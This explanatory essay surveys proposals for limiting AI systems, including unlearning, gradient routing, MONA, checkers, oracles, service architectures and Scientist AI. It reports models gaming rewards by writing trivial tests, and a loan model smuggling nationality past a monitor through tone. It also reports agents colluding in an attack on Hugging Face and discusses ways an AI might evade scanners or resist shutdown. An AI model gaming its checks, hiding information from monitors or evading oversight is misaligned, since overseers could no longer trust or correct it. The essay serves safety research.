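Removing a subject from a finished model, called unlearning, would be much cheaper, but so far the removal hasn't lasted. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training consistently undid existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps or fewer. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles, without trying to restore the biology knowledge. Methods like this seem mostly to block access to the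 knowledge rather than remove it.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes controlling which part of a network stores particular knowledge during training. A network learns by making predictions and using the errors to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. Normally every document adjusts every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments based on the document's subject, so that texts about viruses, for example, mainly change one chosen part of the network. The developers delete that part after training.

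The boundaries of a subject are blurry. In one experiment, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single internal channel, but words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. The researchers call this absorption. It helps when labels are incomplete, because unlabelled texts on a subject tend to collect in the part of the model that already handles it. It also suggests that a developer who deletes one subject may lose some related ones.

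In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter version to a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia. Biology articles could change only the removable part of the model. Articles clearly on other subjects trained the model with that part switched off, so the rest learned to work without it. The researchers then deleted the biology part and counted how many tokens of biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of an ordinary one.

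| How they removed biology | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Deleting biology articles before training | 85 million |
| Also deleting medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Routing biology to a removable part | 92 million |

Routing matched the strictest filter without throwing away the medical and chemical articles, though the model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

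*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up. Its network had a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialized body of code. During training, each text on one of these subjects always updated the matching module, but updated the core only half the time. After training, the developers can switch any module on or off, so a single model offers 16 combinations of abilities. For example, a hospital laboratory could have the virology module while the public does not.

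Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination. In the researchers' comparison of five combinations, their method needed a fifth of the computation and came close to the filtered models in both what it kept and what it removed. It did far better than filtering when half the training texts had no subject labels.

Roland and colleagues measured removal by how far through training a complete model would be when it predicted the subject's text as well as the model meant to lack that subject. A score of 1 means that nothing is missing, and 0 means complete ignorance. With half the labels missing, the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to lack, and the modular model scored 0.60. In an experiment with children's stories, where every story had a label, both methods still left scores above 0.6 on a removed topic. These scores measure the thin layer that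 Arbital describes, since much of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English.

Removing a subject seems to work better as models grow. Among models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more of the removed subject. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over from one subject to another, while large ones learn more that is specific to each subject. If this trend continues, it would ease the worry that a strong general learner will work out the missing knowledge on its own.

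The evidence is thin for the largest models, though. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above, and they suspected that their settings caused an odd result at 5 billion. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they solved problems. When they tried to restore a subject, they used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or an agent, which probably did much to shape the behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

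Filtering is the best established of these methods. According to Shilov and colleagues, leading developers increasingly filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Researchers have improved removable parts several times in small models, but nobody has yet shown that they work in a leading one.

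Even at full scale, removable modules would supply only half of Yudkowsky's scheme. They let operators decide in advance which subjects a copy of the model can draw on, but they don't separate routine searches from wide ones, and a copy with all its modules on can combine subjects freely.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often make a specialist system by training a general model further on one narrow job, but this training can also change the model's behavior outside that job. In early 2025, researchers found that models they had trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

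Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They varied the schedule of the narrow training but found no convincing case in which the model learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after the training. The change on prompts from the narrow task overlapped moderately to strongly with the change on unrelated test questions, so the training had apparently altered something the model uses across subjects.

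One hopeful finding was that the original model's internal activity on a question, before any narrow training, could help predict how badly the trained model would answer it. Developers might use this to guess where the damage will appear, though it would not prevent the damage.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, such as facts about a virus, because a model can learn it only from a small number of documents. Filtering may not work on tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests, because they don't depend on precise facts. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to attack. If this explanation is right, the limit on modeling minds is probably one of the harder ones to impose by filtering, since a model learns about people from nearly everything it reads. It would also mean that a system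 with few abilities can still have bad tendencies, so narrowing a system's job doesn't replace making it behave well.

### Short planning horizons

A system that plans only a little way ahead has less reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, because the benefits of doing so come later. One proposal, from the list in Yudkowsky's novel, is to break a long job into stages and give each stage to a separate copy of the system, which plans only to the end of its own stage. This works only if somebody can describe briefly what each stage should hand on. Each copy may also miss problems that its work causes in later stages. For example, a copy that designs a bracket may produce a shape that the workshop can't machine, and it won't notice unless the description mentions machining.

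Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to recover some of the foresight by having it come from people. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors actions that lead to high total reward over the whole job:

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

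Here γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, training takes into account only

reward now + approval now

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only steps that look sensible to the overseer when the system takes them.

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and then for passing its own tests. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 1 point on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training counts both rewards when evaluating the tests, so easy tests score 2 points and thorough tests 1.6, which pushes the model toward easy tests. MONA counts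 only the reward for the tests themselves, so both kinds score 1 point and training gives no push either way.

That is roughly what happened. The ordinary model learned to write trivial tests, and its score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model scored lower during training but wrote better code. The starting conditions were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write wrong solutions, to leave room for training to improve it.

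In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to pass the information along anyway, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Swapping only the nationalities changed the ordinary model's decisions but not those of the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

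The overseer's approval has to depend on how a step looks, not on how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and based the approval score on the result, the loan model again began to signal nationality through its tone.

MONA has other limits too:

- It does nothing about cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized the tests and returned the expected answers.
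- It leaves the model with a reason to win approval by misleading the overseer about the current step, which is one of the dangers that the ban on modeling minds was meant to address.
- It can't remove a long plan that the model picked up from some other part of its training.
- It gives up good ideas that the overseer can't follow. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its most famous moves looked like a blunder to experts at the time. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

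The tests of MONA with language models had only two steps, and the researchers tested longer sequences only in a small grid world. They advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. That reason looks weaker after the July 2026 attack, in which some agents worked for days. A fair test would now use agents that take thousands of steps, and the two-step results give little evidence of how much useful ability such agents would lose under MONA.

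### A checker that doesn't steer

A planner that looks one day ahead can still cause damage a year later, because it doesn't consider effects that far out. The list in Yudkowsky's novel therefore adds a separate checker, which answers yes-or-no questions about a finished plan, such as "does this have effects over the next year?" A yes raises a warning, but the system doesn't use the answer to choose or adjust its plans. The checker may reason more broadly and further ahead than the planner because it builds nothing.

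This arrangement is inconvenient because a one-word warning doesn't explain how to repair the plan, and the operators will be tempted to have the planner try again until a plan passes. Suppose 99 of every 100 plans are harmful, and the checker catches 90% of harmful plans and passes every safe one. If the operators stop at the first warning, a harmful plan gets through 9.9% of the time. If the planner keeps trying until a plan passes, that plan is harmful about 91% of the time.

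Using the checker in training is riskier still, because the agent can learn ways around it that random attempts would miss. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns to earn money by emailing malicious software. A scanner on outgoing mail would probably catch it. But if developers train the agent on the scanner's verdicts, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the software so the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to avoid this.

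Their loan experiment only partly supports the worry. The model did get information past a monitor used in its training. But in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The model seems to have avoided naming nationality from the start, so training with the monitor may not have taught it to hide anything.

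Hiding the answers from the planner is also not enough if the planner can reason about the checker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so partly to get around a nonexistent check on their records. For a separate checker to work as the novel describes, the planner would have to be unable or unwilling to think about the checker. The studies of filtering and removable parts removed knowledge of biology, nuclear physics and Spanish, but none tried to remove what a model knows about the people and programs that check its work.

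## Proposed systems built from limited parts

Limits on subjects, knowledge and planning each take one ability away from an AI. Several researchers have designed whole systems that leave out an ability, hoping to keep most of the AI's usefulness. Depending on the design, the AI has no means to act, cannot change itself, does not understand people, or has no goals.

### An AI that only answers questions

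The simplest of these designs is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It returns text and has no robots, accounts or tools for doing anything else, and its makers may also restrict the questions it accepts. Arbital's *Oracle* treats an oracle as a kind of task-directed AI, since each question is a limited task.

An oracle can still change the world through what people do with its answers. Suppose patients ask a medical oracle for advice. Surgery would cure 90% of those who had it, but only 30% would agree to it. A diet would cure 40% of those who followed it, and 90% would follow it. If the oracle's makers score its advice by the share of patients who recover, recommending surgery scores 27% and recommending the diet scores 36%. A frightening letter that gets 95% of patients to accept surgery scores 85.5%, so this scoring rewards manipulation.

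Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a system can avoid this by optimizing its advice for what would happen if people took it. The system then has no reason to influence whether they do. In the example, surgery scores 90% and the diet 40%, and the frightening letter adds nothing. Drexler allowed that competition may still favor systems with perversely appealing messages. Unforeseen maxima also remain possible.

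The strongest criticism of oracles is that the safe ones are useless. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents a fictional debate in which Alice defends oracles against Bob. She puts hers in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob suspects that it could manipulate its radio signal or the people who read its answers. Alice adds three layers of simulated computers, tells the oracle nothing about people and limits each answer to a few bits. She would ask it which of two policies is better. Bob replies that an oracle with a faulty goal could pick the policy that helps a hostile AI later.

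Alice ends up with the device mentioned earlier, which only proves theorems chosen in advance. A checker reports yes or no, and thermite then destroys the machine. Bob agrees that this might be safe, but he can't see how it would save the world. Alice then proposes that the machine also suggest which theorems to prove, but this would again give it a wide channel for influencing how people design AI.

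Limiting the length of each answer does little unless people also limit the number of questions. A reader of the entry pointed out that somebody who can ask only yes-or-no questions about a puzzle can ask whether any solution starts with 1, then continue digit by digit. A thousand such answers give a thousand-digit solution.

Supporters can reply that an oracle only has to be safer than the alternatives. According to *Oracle AI*, a LessWrong entry, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AGIs that are free to act. But this safety advantage is easy to lose. A chat model without tools is close to an oracle, and a developer can turn it into an agent by letting it run commands.

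### Systems that don't rewrite themselves or study people

Yudkowsky's typology includes two kinds of task-directed AI that may act in the world. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a system that runs methods people understand on a very large computing cluster. The operators give it a problem, such as designing molecular machines, and it returns a design. They continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. The system can't substantially rewrite itself, so what they learn about its workings remains true.

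The weak point is that a system can change how it thinks without changing its own code. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster, so they built calculators. An AI that would prefer to reason differently might likewise build a separate program that reasons that way. Arbital suggests constant supervision, though it acknowledges that some cases might slip through. It also recommends minimizing the gap between how the system thinks and how it would choose to think.

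Christiano questioned whether self-modification is a distinct danger. AI researchers already use powerful software to design AI, and that software will take over more of the work. He argued that if people can control an AI, its help in designing the next one adds no special difficulty. If it builds successors against their wishes, they have already lost control. He also thought that giving up the gains from this help would require close coordination among developers.

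Yudkowsky replied that AI systems that improve AI will probably contribute almost nothing to controlling it. He cited Eurisko, a program that improved itself somewhat but whose programmer, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every control problem. In his view, the design is useful if a well-funded group can reach advanced AI with known methods before self-improvement offers much of an advantage.

Today's large models only partly fit the description. Their developers know the training procedure, but it produces billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can yet read as an algorithm. Monitoring such a model's thoughts is therefore much harder than the design assumes.

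The remaining kind is the behaviorist genie, which may understand matter and technology but not minds. Arbital sketches two ways to build one. A system that can modify itself would need a way to detect when a problem starts to involve minds and send it to a short list of approved models. The system might also get a somewhat better model of what its programmers intend, provided the model isn't good enough to let the system manipulate them. Alternatively, the builders could start from a known-algorithm system, have people approve each new subject, and never approve human psychology.

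Either version fails if the system forms a model of people that the detector or the supervisors don't recognize. Christiano's objections, that the restriction gives up too much usefulness and hides a deeper fault, apply to both. Arbital's defense, which remains untested, is that few other restrictions would make an AI safer and still leave it able to do something of enormous importance.

### Tools that fill gaps in plans

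Wentworth and Lorell (2024) take another approach in *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, using ordinary tools to explain corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. They observe that people make plans with gaps. Somebody who decides to decorate an apartment with paintings can work out later how to attach them to the wall. Similar gaps appear in many plans, and a tool makes them easy to fill.

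A tool fills a gap in the user's plan and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. A screwdriver that sprays flames from its handle may turn screws well, but it is a bad tool because nobody can safely use it in a wooden building. Since a tool's maker can't know every plan people will use it for, the tool has to work without side effects in a wide range of plans. It should also let people see what is happening and adjust. A drill that gives no sign of a sudden increase in resistance will strip screws and crack wood.

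This account limits side effects but not effort, while the minimality principle would limit both. Wentworth and Lorell don't object to a tool that solves its problem extremely well, as long as the extra optimization doesn't disturb the rest of the plan or make the tool harder to correct.

The user also has to know what to ask for. The operators of the pumping station can ask for a bracket that fits a certain space, but they can't ask a tool to work out what they should want from the station. Wentworth and Lorell similarly argue that people who are confused about alignment can't ask a tool to "solve alignment", because choosing the right subproblems is part of the work.

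One reader objected that an AI might need to do something sweeping, with many side effects and a deep understanding of what people want, and still remain open to correction. Another noted that real drills make noise and vibrate, and proposed permitting any side effect that the operators know about and have approved. The AI would list its plan's effects on the world, and would stop and ask again if it discovered a new one. The list itself affects the operators, and the reader's only answer was to build some approved ways of communicating into the original design.

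Wentworth and Lorell had not yet found a testable definition of a side effect. They think what counts as a side effect depends on how people divide their plans into subproblems, and nobody has precisely characterized how they do this. Designers of impact penalties have a related difficulty in choosing a baseline for measuring change.

### Many services and no central agent

Drexler extended the idea of bounded tools to a whole economy. In his Comprehensive AI Services, people request tasks such as translating a text or designing a part, and specialized services carry them out. Some services develop new services, so the range of available tasks keeps growing until together they can do almost anything. The design has no single agent with broad goals of its own.

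Drexler argued that limiting what a service does needn't limit what it knows. For example, a translation service can use broad knowledge of the world to choose the right word and still only translate. The earlier sea wall example has the same combination of broad knowledge and narrow action. He also argued that AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, because research consists of many separate tasks.

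The strongest objection is that bounded services can recombine into a general agent. Suppose somebody writes a short program to keep the residents of the low-lying city from drowning:

1. The program sends the goal to a planning service, which returns a list of next steps.
2. It passes each step to a service that can carry it out, such as one that designs walls, buys materials or writes letters.
3. It sends the results back to the planning service and asks what to do next.

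The program repeats this until the planning service reports that the city is safe. The program as a whole has a long-term goal, although no service in it does. It can also mix domains freely, which accounted for nearly all the added risk in the earlier calculation. Isolating each service doesn't prevent this, because the program combines them from outside.

Drexler replied that a collection of services isn't equivalent to a single agent. Even if each service behaves rationally, nothing guarantees that together they maximize one common goal, and a service can be harmful without being a general agent. He also thought that collusion among highly capable question-answering systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. But in his report he called for more study of how to avoid agent-like behavior that emerges from services, and warned that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

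These replies work better against services that start acting together by accident than against a program someone writes to combine them. People can instead combine the services themselves and choose each next step, as in Wentworth and Lorell's account. The system then has no general agent unless people stop choosing and approve whatever the planning service suggests.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can collude even when their developer meant to isolate them. Nearly all of those agents were copies of one model, and many faced the same obstacle, so different services with different jobs would probably find it harder to cooperate. But companies often build many products on the same few general models, which makes these services less different than they appear, and a general model told to do a narrow task is not a bounded service in Drexler's sense.

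### Avoiding a dangerous combination

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes a simpler test for which systems to build. He distinguishes autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). An auction bidding bot is highly autonomous, a small language model is fairly general and AlphaGo is extremely capable, but none of them has all three properties at a high level.

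Aguirre would allow what he calls tool AI, which does not combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Its inputs and outputs can be almost anything, from a medical question to a design for a new material. Systems that combine two of these properties are riskier, and he expects that managing them will take major effort. He would limit computing power, make legal liability stricter and require licenses to keep companies from building systems with high levels of all three.

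He admits that staying outside the combination is difficult, because greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests, among other things, training for short planning horizons, which MONA, the method described earlier, tests on a small scale. He also suggests building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Avoiding such questions would also block the planning service in the example above.

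Aguirre also proposes combining ordinary software with several AI components, none of them close to AGI, into systems that are general and capable as a whole. The recombination objection applies directly, since adding autonomy to such a system gives it all three properties. In response, he would keep people centrally involved in the system's decisions and require a guarantee for whatever it does alone. The guarantee would be a numerical estimate of the chance of failure with a justification for that estimate, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

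If ten components each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, at least one fails in about 1% of uses. But a plan that combines domains may do harm even when every component works correctly, so a safety guarantee has to cover the whole system. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide such guarantees, for example that a person can always shut the system down. People can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, but he regards extending this to AI as very ambitious. His answer to whether tool AI would be manageable is "a clear...maybe".

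### Reasoning that people can follow

*Cognitive Emulation*, published in February 2023 by the London AI company Conjecture, proposed systems with readable reasoning and abilities limited to roughly the human range. The systems would copy the steps of human thinking without simulating a brain, so that one that was good at chess, for example, would be good at it for the same reasons that people are. The proposal uses the term "Magic" for computation that works for reasons nobody understands. Builders would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they used it.

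Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that carry out a user's task, such as a piece of research, through steps like those a person would take, shown in language the user can read and edit. Builders would use smaller models trained for particular jobs instead of one large model that does everything. The proposal rules out autonomous agents, swarms of agents and training a system end to end with a process nobody understands. Conjecture suggested that, if builders succeed, these systems could replace the people in any safety scheme without greatly changing how the scheme works.

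Readers' main criticism was that the proposal had no method. Conjecture said it was withholding most technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. One reader called the proposal a list of desirable properties rather than a research plan. Others doubted that systems built this way could keep up with large neural networks. Conjecture conceded that its path to AGI was slower, but said it was deliberately aiming below superintelligence because it saw no safe way to scale autonomous, uninterpretable systems to that level.

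Recombination is also a problem for Conjecture's design. One reader understood the design as moving intelligence out of large networks and into the interaction of smaller parts, so that general intelligence would emerge from the whole. Another disputed the claim that people know how to build safe systems out of human-level parts, citing companies whose leaders race to build AI. Conjecture's design limits what each part can do, but this limits the whole system only if its builders can also understand and predict how the parts interact.

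In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it called "Cognitive Software". The two 2023 accounts contain no test of whether such a system stays within human ability, the property that distinguishes the design from other software built on language models.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, proposed Scientist AI in 2025 and founded LawZero to build it. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. Researchers have done more theoretical work on Scientist AI than on the other designs, and it is easier to see where its limit on goals might fail.

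In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, so they may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. For the Predictor, they would instead convert most of the text into records of who said what. A web page claiming that a medicine works would become the fact that a certain author made that claim on a certain date. Whether the medicine works is a separate unknown, and the Predictor estimates its probability. They would record only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as plain statements of fact.

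A second component, the Explainer, proposes unknown facts that might help to answer a question. Suppose someone asks whether a sea wall will fail, and the Explainer proposes that the clay beneath it may be soft. If the Predictor puts the chance of soft clay at 30%, the chance of failure at 50% with soft clay and 2% without it, the answer is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164

or about 16%. People can check each step, because the system has to express it as a statement in ordinary language.

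#### Predicting without steering

An accurate predictor can still have a reason to influence events. Suppose people trust its forecasts and ask whether their bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, they stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate. But if the makers later grade the predictor by its average squared error, the alarming forecast scores better, with an error of 0.0099 compared with 0.0475 for the calm one.

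Bengio and colleagues therefore train the Predictor only on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after it answers. They call this consequence-invariance. The Predictor can forecast the effects of publishing its own answer, but nothing in its training favors one effect over another. When several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program chooses among them using rules that people wrote and can inspect.

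Before releasing an answer, the same program uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a listed harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In one of LawZero's examples, someone asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing its answer would lead to harm, so the program withholds it.

Bengio and colleagues compare the two risks by their odds. If the risk would otherwise be 0.1%, raising it to 30% multiplies the odds by about 430. Designers would probably want an absolute limit as well as this relative one. If the program allowed the odds to double at most, it would withhold an answer that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million, but release one that raised a risk from 30% to 40%, because that multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

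#### How likely a dangerous Predictor is

Training could still produce a Predictor that hides harm from the check. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The argument groups possible Predictors by how well they do in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favors some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The quantilizer's limit has the same form: a small starting risk multiplied by the largest factor by which selection can increase it.

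R should be small because many serious harms would require a Predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, and few Predictors would do so by chance. C should be small because training never rewards harmful results, so it should not favor such Predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the values I used above are only illustrations, and the theorem is not very reassuring unless someone can estimate the real ones.

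The usual objection is that a network trained to predict well might contain an unintended goal-seeking process. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would either appear in the Explainer's readable statements or require a sustained pattern of errors, which training penalizes. They concede that a network may encode knowledge that it can't express in words, so they haven't fully solved the problem of extracting that knowledge.

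#### Asking what to do next

A harder objection is that people can turn the Predictor into an agent without changing it, so the recombination objection applies even to a single part. A program can list 1,000 possible actions, have the Predictor estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the one with the highest estimate, and repeat. The Predictor still has no goals, but the program around it searches for the actions most likely to achieve one.

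Bengio and colleagues answer that any agency would then be in code that people can read, and that the Predictor would check each action for harm. That is an improvement on goals hidden inside a network. But the same Predictor estimates both an action's benefits and its dangers, and the more actions a program tries, the more likely it is to find one whose danger the Predictor has underestimated. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns coordinated errors that arise in training. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, isolated mistakes, agents built around the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors from its scope.

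The theorem also doesn't cover hostile questions. LawZero expects common tricks to be much less effective, because the Predictor would treat an order to ignore its instructions as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero acknowledges that this needs more study.

#### What LawZero had built

LawZero's practical aim is more modest than a complete Scientist AI. When it launched in June 2025, it planned to use the system to block risky actions by other AI agents and to start with open-source models, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes the immediate goal as a guardrail for existing models, with an entirely new model as a later possibility. The guardrail would be a system without goals that supervises general agents, which may have goals.

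The 2026 paper sets requirements for converting text into records but includes no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes the experiments that would test the theory, and reports that LawZero is now researching agents built on the Predictor. In late July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. By then the design had a mathematical argument behind it but no published test of a full system.

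The table compares what each design limits with what it leaves unlimited.

| Design | What it limits | What it leaves unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Means of acting, and sometimes the questions it accepts | The reasoning behind its answers and what people do with them |
| Known-algorithm AI | Changes to its own methods | Computing power and, unless its operators restrict them, the subjects it works on |
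| Behaviorist genie | How closely it models minds | Knowledge of matter and technology |
| Wentworth and Lorell's tool | Effects outside the gap it fills | How hard it works on the gap |
| Drexler's services | The task of each service | What each service knows and the range of tasks they cover together |
| Aguirre's tool AI | The combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Any one of the three on its own |
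| Cognitive emulation | Ability beyond the human range, and reasoning that people can't follow | What a careless or malicious user does with it |
| Scientist AI | The Predictor's goals, and any reward for the results of its answers | The Predictor's knowledge, and the goals of programs that people build around it |

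## Whether useful tasks can be done with narrow thinking

Each of these designs trades some ability for safety, which is worthwhile only if the resulting system can still do its job. Some of the strongest doubts come from Yudkowsky himself, who thinks the jobs he cares about most can't be done with a safe amount of thinking.

Even the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking may need a lot of it. Suppose people could measure dangerous thinking on a scale from 0 to 100, and that any system above 40 with a serious flaw in its goals would kill everyone. If the plan that needs the least for some job needs 70, builders who follow the principle perfectly will choose it over a plan that needs 90, but their system will still kill everyone if its goals are seriously flawed. The objection is that every job important enough to justify building such a system needs more than 40.

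People can dispute this by denying that the job has to be a pivotal act (something large enough to stop other AIs from causing a catastrophe), or by denying that every pivotal act needs more than 40.

### Strawberries and computer chips

In the podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (MIRI, 2018), Yudkowsky describes a task with no moral difficulty. An AI has to make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, but not the molecular level. Physics allows this, but nobody knows how to do it, so the AI would have to invent the biotechnology. Yudkowsky thinks that getting an AI to put the two strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe is 90%, if not 99%, of the work of alignment.

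Some possible failures resemble the broom that never stops pouring. The AI might build other superintelligences to help, prevent people from switching it off, or surround the plate with fortresses to be slightly more certain that the strawberries are there. A mild search would make the fortresses less likely, because a system that accepts 95% certainty has little use for them. It would do much less to limit the thinking needed for the invention, because stopping at the first adequate plan saves a lot of thinking only if such a plan is easy to find. Here, even the worst acceptable plan may be beyond today's biologists.

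Other versions of the strawberry task add that the AI must then do nothing else. Critics have found this requirement confusing, because the AI has to change other things to get atoms for the second strawberry and energy for the research. One critic argued that even a well-aligned AI would fail, because an AI that cared about people wouldn't stand by while about 155,000 of them die each day. If so, the task may be harder than the alignment work people need to do.

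Another critic saw the task as a very large number of moderately hard problems, many of them specific to one strawberry's genome. This criticism is more important for the minimality principle, because if the work divides up like that, many narrow systems could do most of it and people could supervise combining the results. Otherwise, one system has to consider the whole problem at once.

Yudkowsky's other example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines and uses them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train large AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this and that it isn't the easiest pivotal act to align, since the machines would have to operate all over the open world. He has an easier act in mind but won't name it, because he thinks it is also politically unacceptable. In 2022 he called the GPU example a mild overestimate of the power required for a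 pivotal act.

This weakens the example as evidence, because the objection is about the least thinking that would be enough, and Yudkowsky himself says melting the chips would take more than that. Nobody else can check how dangerous his preferred act would be.

He did give general reasons in 2022 for thinking that no weak system could perform a pivotal act. If people could perform one themselves, they could do it now, and they haven't, so the AI has to work out something that people can't. But then people also can't foresee everything its plan would do, so they can't make the plan safe by checking it first. Nor can they let the AI practice by repeatedly trying and failing at something like melting the world's chips. The builders have to train it on safer problems and hope that its good behavior carries over.

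The weak step in this argument is going from "people can't do it" to "it's dangerous". A chess engine finds moves that no person would find, and it is harmless. People can also often check an answer they couldn't find, such as the factors of a very large number. Yudkowsky's reasoning is more convincing for plans that act on the open world, where checking a plan means predicting what millions of people and machines will do.

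One LessWrong user proposed a job that might fall between the two. An AI as capable as ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's caliber working for 20 years would write a textbook on alignment, and human experts would then verify it. The user argued that there ought to be some range of ability in which a confined AI is smart enough to write the book but not smart enough to deceive its readers. Such a range may well exist, but nobody knows how wide it is, and 200 person-years of work by outstanding mathematicians would be hard for anyone else to check.

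### Ngo, Yudkowsky and Shah

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed these questions online with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years, and that one of them would have to act in that time. Ngo suggested using the AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor choice because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, while one that designs molecular machines has to think about matter.

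Ngo replied that solving intellectual problems seemed less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. A system that has mostly learned to predict, he said, might understand the world better than people do yet lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its makers call it. He expected that any solution that worked would consist 98% of not thinking about dangerous subjects and 2% of thinking about a dangerous subject without producing a plan that kills people.

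They came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach by memorizing a huge number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He knew of no pivotal act that needed only a machine-checkable proof, but said that if someone found one, he would immediately make it his main line of research.

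He argued that science is harder for several reasons. People have to judge the results, because no program can check them. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires modeling it. In many kinds of science it also has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects. He thought an AI that only analyzed data other people had collected would be more dangerous than a theorem prover but perhaps less dangerous than one that ran experiments. He couldn't think of a pivotal act for that kind of AI either.

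Ngo thought that planning of this sort comes in degrees, and that training could give a system a little of it. Yudkowsky compared this to asking people in the sixteenth century for a single dose of an mRNA vaccine. That would hardly be easier than asking for millions, because a civilization that can make one dose has nearly everything it needs to make the rest.

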